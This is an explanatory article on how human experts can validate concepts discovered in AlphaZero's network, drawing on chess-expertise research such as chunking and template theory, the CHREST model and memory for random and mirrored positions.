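# What the cognitive science of chess expertise says about humans validating alien AI concepts

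## What does it mean for a human expert to validate a machine's concept?

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing with a rook on the square h5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first rank, and begins to regroup on the other side of the board.

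Qc1 goes against a chess player's instincts because it takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to reorganise. But White has no way to break through near the king, and the researchers describe the regrouping as the only plan that keeps an advantage. AlphaZero's main line ends with White better after eight White moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that a grandmaster with a fixed amount of time for this position missed the idea and chose Rxh5, thinking it was White's only way to equalise.

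If the grandmaster now reads AlphaZero's line and approves of it, the approval might mean that Qc1 is a good move, that AlphaZero plays Qc1 because of the particular idea the researchers attribute to it, or that the grandmaster has understood this idea and could use it in another game. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so "an expert validated it" is ambiguous. The ambiguity matters more as AI systems overtake experts, who then have to judge ideas they would not have found themselves.

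### Concepts, shared and alien

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because somebody can use it to solve a task, and it is a unit because it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. They test for both by checking whether the concept transfers to another agent. In their everyday example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can then pick out beaks on birds. Similarly, a chess player who has grasped a concept should be able to find moves in positions that nobody has explained to them.

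A machine concept is a unit of knowledge that an AI system uses to solve a task. In the AlphaZero study, it is a direction in the network's internal activity. The network converts each chess position into thousands of numbers, and a concept is a weighted combination of some of them. This definition assumes that the network stores concepts linearly, and the researchers accept that they may miss concepts stored differently. The position with Qc1 is a prototype, a position they chose because it exemplifies one of these concepts.

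The researchers also divide knowledge into regions. H is what humans know, and M is what machines know. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. An alien concept is one in M−H, with no counterpart in what human experts in the field know. The researchers' example comes from Go, where move 37 by the program AlphaGo surprised both its opponent, Lee Sedol, and the commentators.

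AlphaZero's concepts overlap heavily with human ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted simple formulas to predict human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network. The concepts ranged from king safety to whether a player still has both bishops. Many of the formulas worked well, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The relative piece values that best explained the network's evaluations also settled close to the ones beginners learn. Most of the patterns the team extracted from the network's later layers remained unexplained, but this is weak evidence of alien concepts because some of them may correspond to human ideas that nobody had thought to test.

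The border between shared and alien concepts is blurry. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind Qc1 roughly as dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Every strong player knows how to regroup pieces, but doing it here, in the middle of a promising attack, seems to be unfamiliar. The researchers also count new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a concept can be new to humans even if humans already know all of its parts.

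In one puzzle, AlphaZero plays Qa1, a move that works only if White has calculated precisely that Black's attack will fail. The grandmaster remarked that keeping the queens on the board would be a real worry. A human can check the calculation afterwards and agree that the move works, but learning the idea does not give them the ability to do such calculations during a game.

### What an expert can certify

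An expert who certifies an output as correct needs a standard of correctness, and chess players do not all use the same one. In one of the study's positions, AlphaZero pushes a pawn and forces a draw. The grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn but called the push "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also draw and leave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero was trained on the assumption that its opponent is as strong as itself, and against such an opponent one drawing move is as good as another. The disagreement is about what a good move should achieve, so counting the grandmaster's rejection as an error means adopting AlphaZero's standard.

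The moves on the board do not show whether AlphaZero's output rests on the claimed concept, because AlphaZero could have played Qc1 for several reasons. The grandmasters never saw labels for the concepts, so their approval of a move could not confirm any description of the idea behind it. Evidence that AlphaZero used the concept has to come from inside the network. Even there, a formula that predicts a concept from the network's activity shows only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge.

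A stronger test is to interfere with the network. Schut and colleagues did this with known strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece. They shifted the network's activity in the direction of a theme and measured how often the network then chose the right move in puzzles on that theme. The shift could raise the score, and it helped most for the directions that had best captured their theme in an earlier test. This supports the view that AlphaZero uses such directions when it picks a move, which a grandmaster could not establish by analysing the position.

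One grandmaster, asked to solve a puzzle without help, found the same pawn advance as AlphaZero and understood the general plan. But the grandmaster hadn't thought of AlphaZero's next step, a quiet queen move behind the pawns to prepare their slow advance. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move. Two puzzles are too few to say much about what a person knows, but they show that someone can find the correct move while only partly understanding the idea behind it.

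Absorbing a machine concept means learning it well enough to apply it correctly to new cases. This definition is deliberately demanding, because an expert can praise a line of play or explain it fluently without having absorbed the concept behind it.

### The possible verdicts

Here, a concept is sound if acting on it leads to good decisions in the cases where it applies. An expert judges a proposed concept correctly by accepting it when it is sound or rejecting it when it is unsound, and makes an error by rejecting a sound concept or accepting an unsound one.

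| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept is sound and the machine has it** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken rejection |
| **Concept is unsound, or the machine does not have it** | False endorsement | Correct rejection |

A false endorsement is the approval of a concept that is unsound or that the machine does not have. The second case is easy to forget. A grandmaster could approve a sensible chess principle that someone had wrongly attributed to AlphaZero, even though the network uses nothing like it.

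How strongly an expert's approval supports a concept depends on how often the expert accepts good concepts and how often they accept bad ones. In an invented example, half of the proposed concepts are good, and an expert accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a concept is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If the expert accepted only 10% of the bad concepts, approval would raise it to 90%. An expert who accepts everything never rejects a good concept, but their approval carries no information. A record of how often experts accept good concepts is therefore of little use unless it also shows how often they accept bad ones.

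The table also leaves out one kind of error, in which the expert mistakes the machine's concept for a different, usually more familiar one. Suppose a grandmaster looks at Qc1 and concludes that a player should bring the queen home when an attack stalls. That is reasonable advice, so the grandmaster accepts it. Because the machine's concept is also sound, an observer would record a correct acceptance in the top left cell, even though the grandmaster accepted a different concept.

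A test can also fail to detect a misreading. If the familiar idea and the machine's idea lead to the same move in every test position, a player who holds the familiar one will get full marks. The test has to include positions where the two ideas lead to different moves, and whoever builds it needs a fairly good guess about what the misreading would be. This is hard for an alien concept, which has no agreed description to compare against.

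### Engines and AlphaZero

An engine is a program that plays chess and evaluates positions. Engines passed the best humans long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For the next two decades, the leading engines worked in broadly the same way. Programmers, with help from grandmasters, wrote down features of a position such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king. The engine weighted each feature and added up the results to score the position. It then searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations, skipping branches it could prove were no better than one it had already examined.

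AlphaZero replaced the handwritten features with a neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules and started it from random play (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, favouring moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

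After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish, then a champion engine. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it depended much more on judging which moves were worth examining. That selectivity is a reason to look for concepts inside the network. But what it learned is specific to chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

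A move such as Qc1 is the product of both the network and the search, which complicates the question of what an expert is validating. The network's first choice is comparable to a human player's list of candidate moves, and the search can change it. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for concepts that fit both the network's activity and the sequences of moves the search chose.

### Why chess suits the question

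Chess players have a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings gives the score that each can expect, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Chess ratings measure expert skill with a precision that few other fields have. Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score per game is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and about 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower. Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind him. Carlsen would therefore expect to score about 52% against either. Of the four grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, three had ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700.

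Ratings are comparable only among players who compete with each other, directly or through common opponents. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer random chess, a variant with a shuffled starting position. That rating comes from games between engines, so subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from it would not give a meaningful number, although Stockfish is clearly stronger.

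The other advantage of chess is that researchers can check the experts' verdicts. For positions with few pieces, the check is exact, because a database called an endgame tablebase gives the result of every such position with perfect play. Programmers build a tablebase by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards, one move at a time, to find the positions that lead to them by force. Complete tablebases exist for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They have shown that some endings experts had believed to be drawn are wins.

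The position with Qc1 has far more than seven pieces, so no tablebase can settle it. The best available check is a strong engine with plenty of time, which gives very good evidence but not proof. Schut and colleagues argue that usefulness is still easier to validate in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine, and that centuries of chess literature give a fairly clear picture of what humans already know. Psychologists have also studied chess masters for decades, so there is independent evidence about how they see and remember positions.

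The AlphaZero study used a narrower check, marking a grandmaster's answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's own move. AlphaZero's move is probably a good guide to the best move in most positions, but this check can penalise a sound alternative. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster preferred to put the rook or the king on e1. Schut and colleagues concede that this puzzle was uninformative because White had many other viable moves.

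## What does a chess master hold in memory?

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. He found surprisingly little difference in their approach. According to the summary in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead. But masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

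The difference was much clearer when de Groot tested memory. He showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, while his weakest player, a strong club player, barely reached 50%. Masters' advantage almost vanishes when the pieces stand on random squares, so they do not simply have better memories.

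### Finding the chunks

William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After seeing a middlegame position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. De Groot's masters had typically placed 23 or 24. Chase and Simon's master complained that some positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange. His score rose to 81% on nine new positions that avoided exchanges. He recognised four of the nine but recalled them only slightly better than the rest, placing 83% of the pieces correctly compared with 79%.

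Short-term memory, which keeps a little information available for immediate use, holds only about seven items by the estimate Chase and Simon used. A player can hold sixteen pieces in it only by storing them in groups, which Chase and Simon called chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of items, such as a castled king with its pawns, that a person stores and recognises as one unit.

To find out where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view on a second board. They assumed that a player picks up one chunk per glance. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces if they didn't look back at the position, but took about three seconds if they did. The researchers therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as a boundary between chunks.

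They then checked these boundaries against the chess relations between successive pieces: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces placed in quick succession shared far more relations than chance would produce, while pieces placed on either side of a long pause shared close to the number expected by chance. The pattern of relations for quick pairs in the memory test correlated at 0.89 with the pattern for pairs copied in one glance, but at 0.10 with the pattern for pairs copied with a glance in between.

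The two-second boundary has held up well. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the comparison with 26 players, using a computer screen. After they subtracted the time spent moving the mouse, about 80% of the intervals within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1% of those between glances.

In the 1973 study, over three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 compared with 5.7 for the club player and 5.3 for the beginner. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because they attributed the master's advantage to larger chunks rather than a larger short-term memory.

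The best-known estimate of how many chunks a chess master holds in memory, 50,000, comes from work with a computer program that Simon wrote with Kevin Gilmartin. The program stored chunks and recalled positions better than a strong club player but worse than a master. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and later writers often quote a figure in the middle. Simon and Chase compared this to the number of words a competent English speaker knows and thought that learning so many patterns would take at least ten years. The figure is only a rough guide, since it was extrapolated from a program weaker than a master and nobody counted a master's chunks.

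### From a glance to a move

Chase and Simon's chunking theory explains how a stored pattern can lead to a move. The fullest account of the steps comes from CHREST, a computer model that implements a later version of the theory and simulates how players of different strength recall positions. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* describes how the model works.

The program first fixes its simulated gaze on one square, which brings every piece within two squares of it into view. It sorts these pieces through a discrimination net, a branching set of tests that works like an index to long-term memory. Each test checks the next piece and its square. If a white king is on g1, for example, the program might follow one branch and then test for a pawn on g2. Each path ends at a stored chunk, which the program recognises if it matches the pieces on the board.

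It then places a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory. The details stay in long-term memory, so a chunk of six pieces takes up no more room in short-term memory than a single pawn. The largest chunk found so far helps determine where the program looks next. If that chunk offers no guidance, the program may look at a conspicuous piece, follow a line of attack or defence, or turn to a part of the board it has not visited. Human eye movements fit this model reasonably well. Masters' fixations are shorter than novices' and cover more of the board, and they fall more often on the edges of squares, as they would if masters were looking at groups of pieces.

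Recognising a chunk can also bring a move or plan to mind. Chase and Simon treated chunks as the "if" part of if–then rules. A player who sees an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files, may think of putting a knight in front of it. The player then imagines the move on what Chase and Simon called the mind's eye, an internal picture of the board. The imagined position contains new chunks, which suggest further moves to imagine.

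If this account is right, a player shown the position where AlphaZero retreated with Qc1 will probably think of the attacking move Rxh5 well before Qc1. The player may overlook Qc1 rather than reject it, because no familiar pattern brings it to mind.

Players may also be unaware of the patterns they use. When de Groot and Fernand Gobet asked masters to describe positions they had just seen, the masters talked about openings and plans but almost never mentioned clusters of pieces linked by attack or defence. Either the clusters were too obvious to mention or the masters had no words for them. Either way, a master explaining a judgement can leave out the recognised patterns that led to it. This is a reason for caution when an expert explains why a machine's move is good.

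### Holding's objections

The psychologist Dennis Holding attacked chunking theory in a 1985 book and a 1992 article. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon go through his objections and accept two.

One concerned the speed of storage. Under the original theory, a player who sees a position for five seconds has no time to store it in long-term memory, since learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. The player has only the pointers in short-term memory, so another demanding task should erase them. But Neil Charness had found in 1976 that players lost only 6 to 8% of their recall after spending 30 seconds on other work. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced recall only slightly.

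Holding also argued that chunks of four or five pieces are too small to contain the knowledge masters show when they describe a whole position. Gobet and Simon concede this too, but they point out that even a small chunk can suggest a good tactical move.

Gobet and Simon (1996) reject Holding's claim that 50,000 chunks is far too many. Holding thought that about 2,500 might be enough if a chunk records where pieces stand relative to each other but not which squares they occupy, because a player could then reuse the same chunk anywhere on the board. But masters recall a position less well when experimenters shift or mirror it. There is also a good chess reason to remember the squares. Gobet and Simon give the example of a white knight on c3 beside pawns on c4 and d4. The knight controls eight squares there, but only four if the group moves two files to the left.

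The remaining objection was that chunking theory neglects conceptual knowledge, much of which Holding believed to be verbal. Gobet and Simon answer with experiments in which players did a second task while they memorised positions or looked for moves. Players did worse when the second task occupied visual and spatial memory, but not when it only occupied speech. This is good evidence that players do not store positions by talking to themselves, but weaker evidence against the importance of concepts, since a player can have a concept without putting it into words.

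### Templates

Gobet and Simon proposed template theory to answer the two objections they accepted. The theory keeps the chunks and the discrimination net, but adds that some chunks that recur often grow into templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots that a player can quickly fill with details of the current position.

In CHREST, templates form as the program studies thousands of positions from masters' games. A chunk must contain at least five elements to become a template. The program then checks the larger chunks that branch off from it in the net. If more than three of them share the same kind of information, such as a particular square or type of piece, the program creates a slot for that information. For example, a structure in which White's rook often appears on different squares would acquire a slot for the rook.

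The program assigns a time to each operation, mostly taken from earlier work on how people memorise verbal material:

| Operation in CHREST | Time |
|---|---|
| Put a recognised chunk into short-term memory | 0.05 seconds |
| Fill a slot in a template | 0.25 seconds |
| Add information to an existing chunk | 2 seconds |
| Learn a new chunk | 8 seconds |

Filling a slot in a template stores information in long-term memory about 30 times faster than learning a new chunk, which is how a master can remember a briefly shown position after an interruption. But the master must already have the template, and learning one takes at least several minutes and possibly much longer.

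Gobet and Simon tested the model against 20 players who saw positions for between 1 and 60 seconds. This curve fitted the players' results better than the alternatives they tried:

P = 100 − B × e^(−c(t − 1))

P is the percentage of pieces recalled, and t is the viewing time in seconds. B is the percentage still missing after one second, and c measures how quickly that percentage falls with more viewing time. B was about 29 for masters and about 75 for strong club players, while c was 0.435 for masters and 0.033 for club players. At five seconds, the curves give recall of about 95% for masters and 34% for club players.

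CHREST produced curves of the same shape with nets of 500 chunks for club players, 10,000 for the middle group, and 300,000 for masters. With one second of viewing, the master-level net recalled 55%, compared with 71% for human masters. Switching off the slots cut its recall with ten seconds of viewing from 84% to 64.5%, while human masters averaged 92%.

The slots therefore matter in the model. The sizes of the nets are less informative, because Gobet and Simon chose them to match human recall after five seconds. They acknowledge having no strong independent evidence of how many chunks a master knows, and their largest net is six times the usual estimate of 50,000.

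### One opening, encoded in two ways

One of CHREST's templates fits the King's Indian Defence, an opening in which Black places a bishop on g7 behind a pawn on g6 and lets White occupy the centre. The template's core contains 13 pieces. White has pawns on c4, e4, f3, g2 and h2, a knight on c3 and a bishop on e3. Black has pawns on c6, d6, f7 and g6, a knight on c5 and a bishop on g7. In Gobet and Simon's example position, the slots add White's king on g1, rook on e1 and bishop on f1, and Black's knight on d7 and pawn on b7, for a total of 18 pieces.

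A player who had only small chunks might divide these pieces as follows:

- White's king with the pawns on f3, g2 and h2 (four pieces)
- White's rook on e1 and bishop on f1 (two pieces)
- White's pawns on c4 and e4 with the knight and bishop behind them (four pieces)
- Black's bishop on g7 with the pawns on f7 and g6 (three pieces)
- Black's pawns on b7, c6 and d6 with the two knights (five pieces)

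Five chunks would fit into a short-term memory that holds seven. In the CHREST model, however, visual short-term memory holds only three chunks, and the three largest groups in this division contain just 13 pieces.

With the template, the player needs only one pointer for all 18 pieces. Filling the five slots takes 1.25 seconds, but adding the same five pieces one at a time to an ordinary chunk would take about 10. The player still has room for two more chunks from elsewhere on the board. According to template theory, the template also links to the name of the opening and its usual plans and moves.

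This efficiency can cause errors in recall. CHREST can recognise a chunk after checking only some of its pieces, and it then recalls the unchecked pieces from the stored version, even if they stand elsewhere on the actual board. A slot can also start with a default value, the usual place for a piece in that opening. If the actual position differs, the player has to notice the difference to correct it.

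### Several boards at once

Gobet and Simon challenged the original theory further in *Templates in chess memory* (1996). They showed players, from strong club level to grandmaster, up to five positions in a row for five seconds each. Under the original theory, a player holding seven chunks of five pieces each could recall at most 35 pieces in total, however many boards there were.

As the researchers added boards, players recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces but more pieces in total, and the stronger players recalled more than the original theory allows. Players also did better with more time between boards, which fits the idea that they used the gaps to store something in long-term memory. Most could recall about four or five boards before their accuracy dropped below roughly 60%.

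With practice, one chess master went much further, gradually increasing the number of boards to nine with an average accuracy above 70% and placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. He saw each board for eight seconds and used a memory technique that linked positions to the names of famous players. His result shows what training can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how masters normally remember positions.

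According to template theory, the player in this experiment keeps one template per board. The player holds some of the pointers to these templates in short-term memory and has time to store a few others in long-term memory. Players did remember the first and last boards best, as one would expect if they used both kinds of memory. But the experiment cannot show that templates are the right explanation, since any theory with fast storage in long-term memory could account for much of the result.

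### Two rival theories

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed such a theory, called long-term working memory, in 1995. It grew out of research on people who had trained themselves to remember up to 100 digits read out at one per second. They had prepared sets of memory locations, called retrieval structures, in which they could quickly store new material and find it again. Orators in ancient Rome did something similar when they memorised a speech by imagining its parts in different places along a familiar route.

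Ericsson and Kintsch suggested that strong chess players have a retrieval structure that mirrors the 64 squares of the board. Players can attach pieces to the squares, combine them at higher levels and connect them to other knowledge. Since the information goes straight into long-term memory, an interruption should do little harm. The idea of slots in template theory draws heavily on this research.

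Gobet's main criticism is that players would have to store pieces too quickly. To store a full board of 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would have to attach each piece to its square in about 0.16 seconds, while the trained memorisers needed at least a second per item. If players could store single pieces this quickly, they should also do well with random positions, and they don't. Ericsson and Kintsch could reply that players attach whole patterns to the structure. That would avoid the problem, but the explanation would then depend mostly on pattern recognition, as it does in template theory.

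Holding's own theory was SEEK, short for search, evaluation and knowledge. He thought that masters search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately and know more, and that their knowledge is general and largely verbal. In this theory, a master remembers a new position as a combination of common themes, or as a familiar type of position with some differences, and does not need thousands of exact patterns. This fits the way masters talk about chess. But Holding did not say how a player finds the right theme or how long it takes, which matters because masters can recall about 70% of a position after seeing it for one second.

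Gobet co-authored template theory, so his comparison of the theories is not neutral. He also gives much weight to precise predictions, which favours a theory that exists as a working program. That standard seems fair for the recall of pieces, where there are good numbers to predict. It is less helpful for judging ideas about plans and understanding, which none of the theories describes in comparable detail.

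### How many chunks at once?

Chunking theory predicts that a player holds about seven chunks of up to five or so pieces, while template theory predicts about three chunks, some of them very large. Chase and Simon's results seemed to fit chunking theory better, but their players were handling real pieces. A hand can hold only about half a dozen pieces, and a player who pauses to pick up more appears to have started a new chunk.

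Gobet and Clarkson tested this explanation in *Chunks in expert memory* by having the same 12 players reconstruct positions on both a physical board and a computer screen. The players recalled equally many pieces on each. On the physical board, the masters' largest chunks averaged 7.5 pieces, and they recalled 4.5 chunks per position. On the screen, the masters' largest chunks averaged 14.8 pieces, and players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks. Handling physical pieces therefore seems to break the same memory into more and smaller chunks.

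The evidence favours template theory, although only four masters took part. It also depends on the two-second rule. When Gobet and Clarkson instead asked the players to circle pieces that belonged together, the groups averaged 3.9 pieces in game positions, against 9.8 for the chunks identified by copying. The researchers suspect that players were tired by then and interpreted the instructions differently. Players may also join smaller chunks while placing the pieces.

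A small training study is consistent with the computer results. For *In Search of Templates*, Gobet and Jackson (2001) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over 15 sessions. Their recall improved as their chunks grew, but they consistently recalled three chunks or fewer.

### Recognition and search

Holding argued that chunking theory leaves out search, which means calculating what happens after each move. He and Robert Reynolds had asked players to choose moves in random positions. Stronger players did not remember these positions better than weaker players, but they searched more effectively for good moves. This should not have happened if skill were only a matter of recognising the position on the board.

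Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while searching. A position that starts out random can become more familiar after a few moves, and a memory test of the starting position would miss this. The reply is consistent with what Chase and Simon wrote in 1973, but it means the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A test that could would have to measure what players recognise during the search.

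Later studies have corrected de Groot's picture slightly by finding that stronger players do search a little deeper on average, though not more widely. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), by Gobet, suggests that templates could help them quickly store what the search has found, think in terms of types of position as well as individual moves, and restore fading details of the imagined board.

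So the choice between recognition and search was partly a false one, because the two work together. Recognition narrows the search to a few promising moves, and search can show that one of them is a mistake. When a master checks a machine's idea without an engine, the check is limited by which replies the master thinks of.

The objection about conceptual knowledge has proved harder to answer. David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang tested 79 players' memory and chess knowledge and asked about their experience. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* explains that players who knew more about chess remembered positions better, even after the researchers controlled for experience. This does not prove that the concepts caused the better memory, because players estimated their own experience, and those who study strategy may also have seen more useful patterns in the same number of hours.

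The article illustrates conceptual knowledge with the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind its own side's pawns because they stand on squares of its colour. Two positions can both contain a bad bishop without sharing any arrangement of pieces. CHREST tests only which pieces stand on which squares, and Gobet and Simon accept that human players presumably test for threats, plans and other concepts too. The model's success at predicting recall is therefore strong evidence about how masters store arrangements of pieces, but much weaker evidence about how they store ideas. The regrouping behind Qc1 seems closer to a bad bishop than to a castled king, since no fixed set of squares defines it.

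## What happens to a master's memory when the position is unfamiliar?

If masters remember positions by recognising chunks and templates from earlier games, their memory should get worse as a position looks less like those games. Psychologists have tested this with positions that are unfamiliar to different degrees. The least unfamiliar are normal positions from openings the player doesn't play. Mirrored positions are less familiar, and positions with randomly scattered pieces are less familiar still. The results matter for alien concepts because an expert who meets one has no stored pattern that matches it.

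### Random positions

De Groot and his students in Amsterdam tested players' memory for random positions in 1964. *Memory for the Meaningless* (Gobet, 1998) reports that players of every strength did equally badly, and that the researchers thought this too obvious to publish. Chase and Simon repeated the experiment in 1973 with their three players. On random boards the beginner placed about 3 pieces correctly, the club player 2.5 and the master 2. For more than two decades afterwards, textbooks taught that masters lose their whole advantage in random positions.

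Gobet and Simon began to doubt the textbook result while developing CHREST, because the program recalled random positions slightly better as it learned more chunks. A few familiar groups of pieces turn up by accident on random boards, and a larger store of chunks is more likely to include them. Gobet and Simon then went back to the published experiments.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found 13 experiments that had shown players random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, the exception being Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would have a probability of 0.0017. Most of the experiments had tested too few players to detect such a small effect. A player rated 400 Elo points higher recalls about one more piece from a random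 position, compared with about five more from a game position.

One of these experiments gave no sign that masters do better by guessing more often. Masters put an average of 2.4 pieces on wrong squares, compared with 5.5 for players just below master level and 3.9 for strong club players, although the differences were not statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that masters know the board itself better. For example, they are better than novices at saying whether a square such as e4 is light or dark, and this could help them remember where a piece stood.

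*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reviews 45 studies with 1,401 participants to check whether the effect exists outside chess. The fields included music, programming, bridge and sport. Experts remembered random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 24 studies with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. It fell to 0.29 after a correction for publication bias, which arises when small studies with weak results stay unpublished.

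The correlation was highest in music, at 0.69, compared with 0.42 in games and 0.36 in programming. Sala and Gobet suspect that the random music sequences were not very random. Some experiments used only five notes with nine possible positions each, so a random sequence could easily resemble a real one. The correlations for sport and the remaining fields were lower and not statistically significant.

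The meta-analysis cannot establish that chunks cause the advantage, since experts might have better working memory. Sala and Gobet think this unlikely because the experts were often older than the novices, and working memory declines with age. If chunks are the cause, experts can recognise familiar pieces of structure in meaningless material. An expert's feeling that part of a machine's output is familiar would then be weak evidence that the output makes sense.

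### Swapping and mixing quarters of the board

A random board lacks almost everything a player could use: the usual squares, the relations between pieces and the overall plan. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma cut positions into quarters to separate these factors.

In one experiment, Saariluoma swapped two quarters of a chess position and showed the result for five seconds to players ranging from club level to just below master. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, report that players remembered the untouched quarters well, though not as well as in a normal position. They remembered the swapped quarters worse than random positions. When Saariluoma moved all four quarters, recall of the whole board fell close to the level for random positions.

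The pieces within a swapped quarter keep their relations to each other, so a player who stored only relations should still recognise them. But swapped quarters are easy to spot, because White's pieces appear where Black's usually stand and vice versa. Players may have ignored those quarters and spent the five seconds on the rest of the board.

Saariluoma avoided this problem by building hybrid positions, taking each quarter from a different game and leaving it in its original corner. A hybrid has no coherent plan behind it, and some could never arise in a legal game, but players recalled hybrids about as well as real positions. The quarters therefore contained most of what players needed for recall, as long as the pieces stood on their usual squares. So a player can remember a position well even if it makes no sense as a whole.

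In another experiment, Saariluoma dictated moves, one every two seconds, to players who could not see a board, then asked them where the pieces stood. Gobet reports that after 15 moves masters could place nearly every piece, whether the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. After 25 moves, when the random positions had become stranger, their accuracy was still close to 90% for real games but had dropped to 60% for random legal ones. When the random moves could also break the rules, masters recalled less than 20% of the position after 15 moves.

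Random legal moves make a position unfamiliar much more slowly than random illegal moves do, so masters can still find chunks for a while. If this explanation is right, a master can follow senseless play fairly easily until the pieces are far from their usual places.

### Mirror images

Swapping quarters breaks the relations between pieces in different parts of the board. Gobet and Simon wanted to move the pieces while keeping every relation, so they used mirror images. They prepared positions in four versions:

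- the original position
- the position with the colours exchanged, so that White's arrangement becomes Black's
- the position with left and right exchanged, so that a king on g1 moves to b1
- the position with both changes

Swapping left and right in a position, or swapping the colours, preserves every attack and defence and makes no difference to the chess, except in rare cases where a player can still castle. If White is winning in the original, White is still winning after left and right are swapped, and Black is winning after the colours are swapped.

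Gobet and Simon first tested a simplified version of CHREST, which ties every chunk to exact squares. They gave it 50 new positions in all four versions. Averaged over 14 nets of different sizes, the program recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 63.2% with the colours exchanged. Recall fell to 53.3% with left and right exchanged, and to 52.5% with both changes.

The position of the king probably explains much of this difference. In a database of 10,500 games, more than 80% of kings stood on the right-hand side of the board, as White sees it, after 20 moves. Exchanging left and right moves them to the other side, where only about 8% of kings stood, while exchanging the colours leaves them on the usual side.

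In the human experiment, 25 players saw each position on a computer screen for five seconds. Exchanging the colours made no reliable difference, so the table groups the versions only by whether left and right were exchanged.

| Players | Left and right kept | Left and right exchanged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 masters (average Elo 2395) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 points |
| 11 players just below master level (2146) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 points |
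| 9 strong club players (1890) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 points |

The players lost 10.3 points on average, close to the program's 11.4. Their errors were mostly omissions, and they did not place many more pieces on wrong squares. Masters omitted an average of 6 pieces when positions were mirrored left to right, compared with 2 in normal positions. Gobet and Simon questioned the players afterwards and found no sign that any of them had recognised how the positions had changed.

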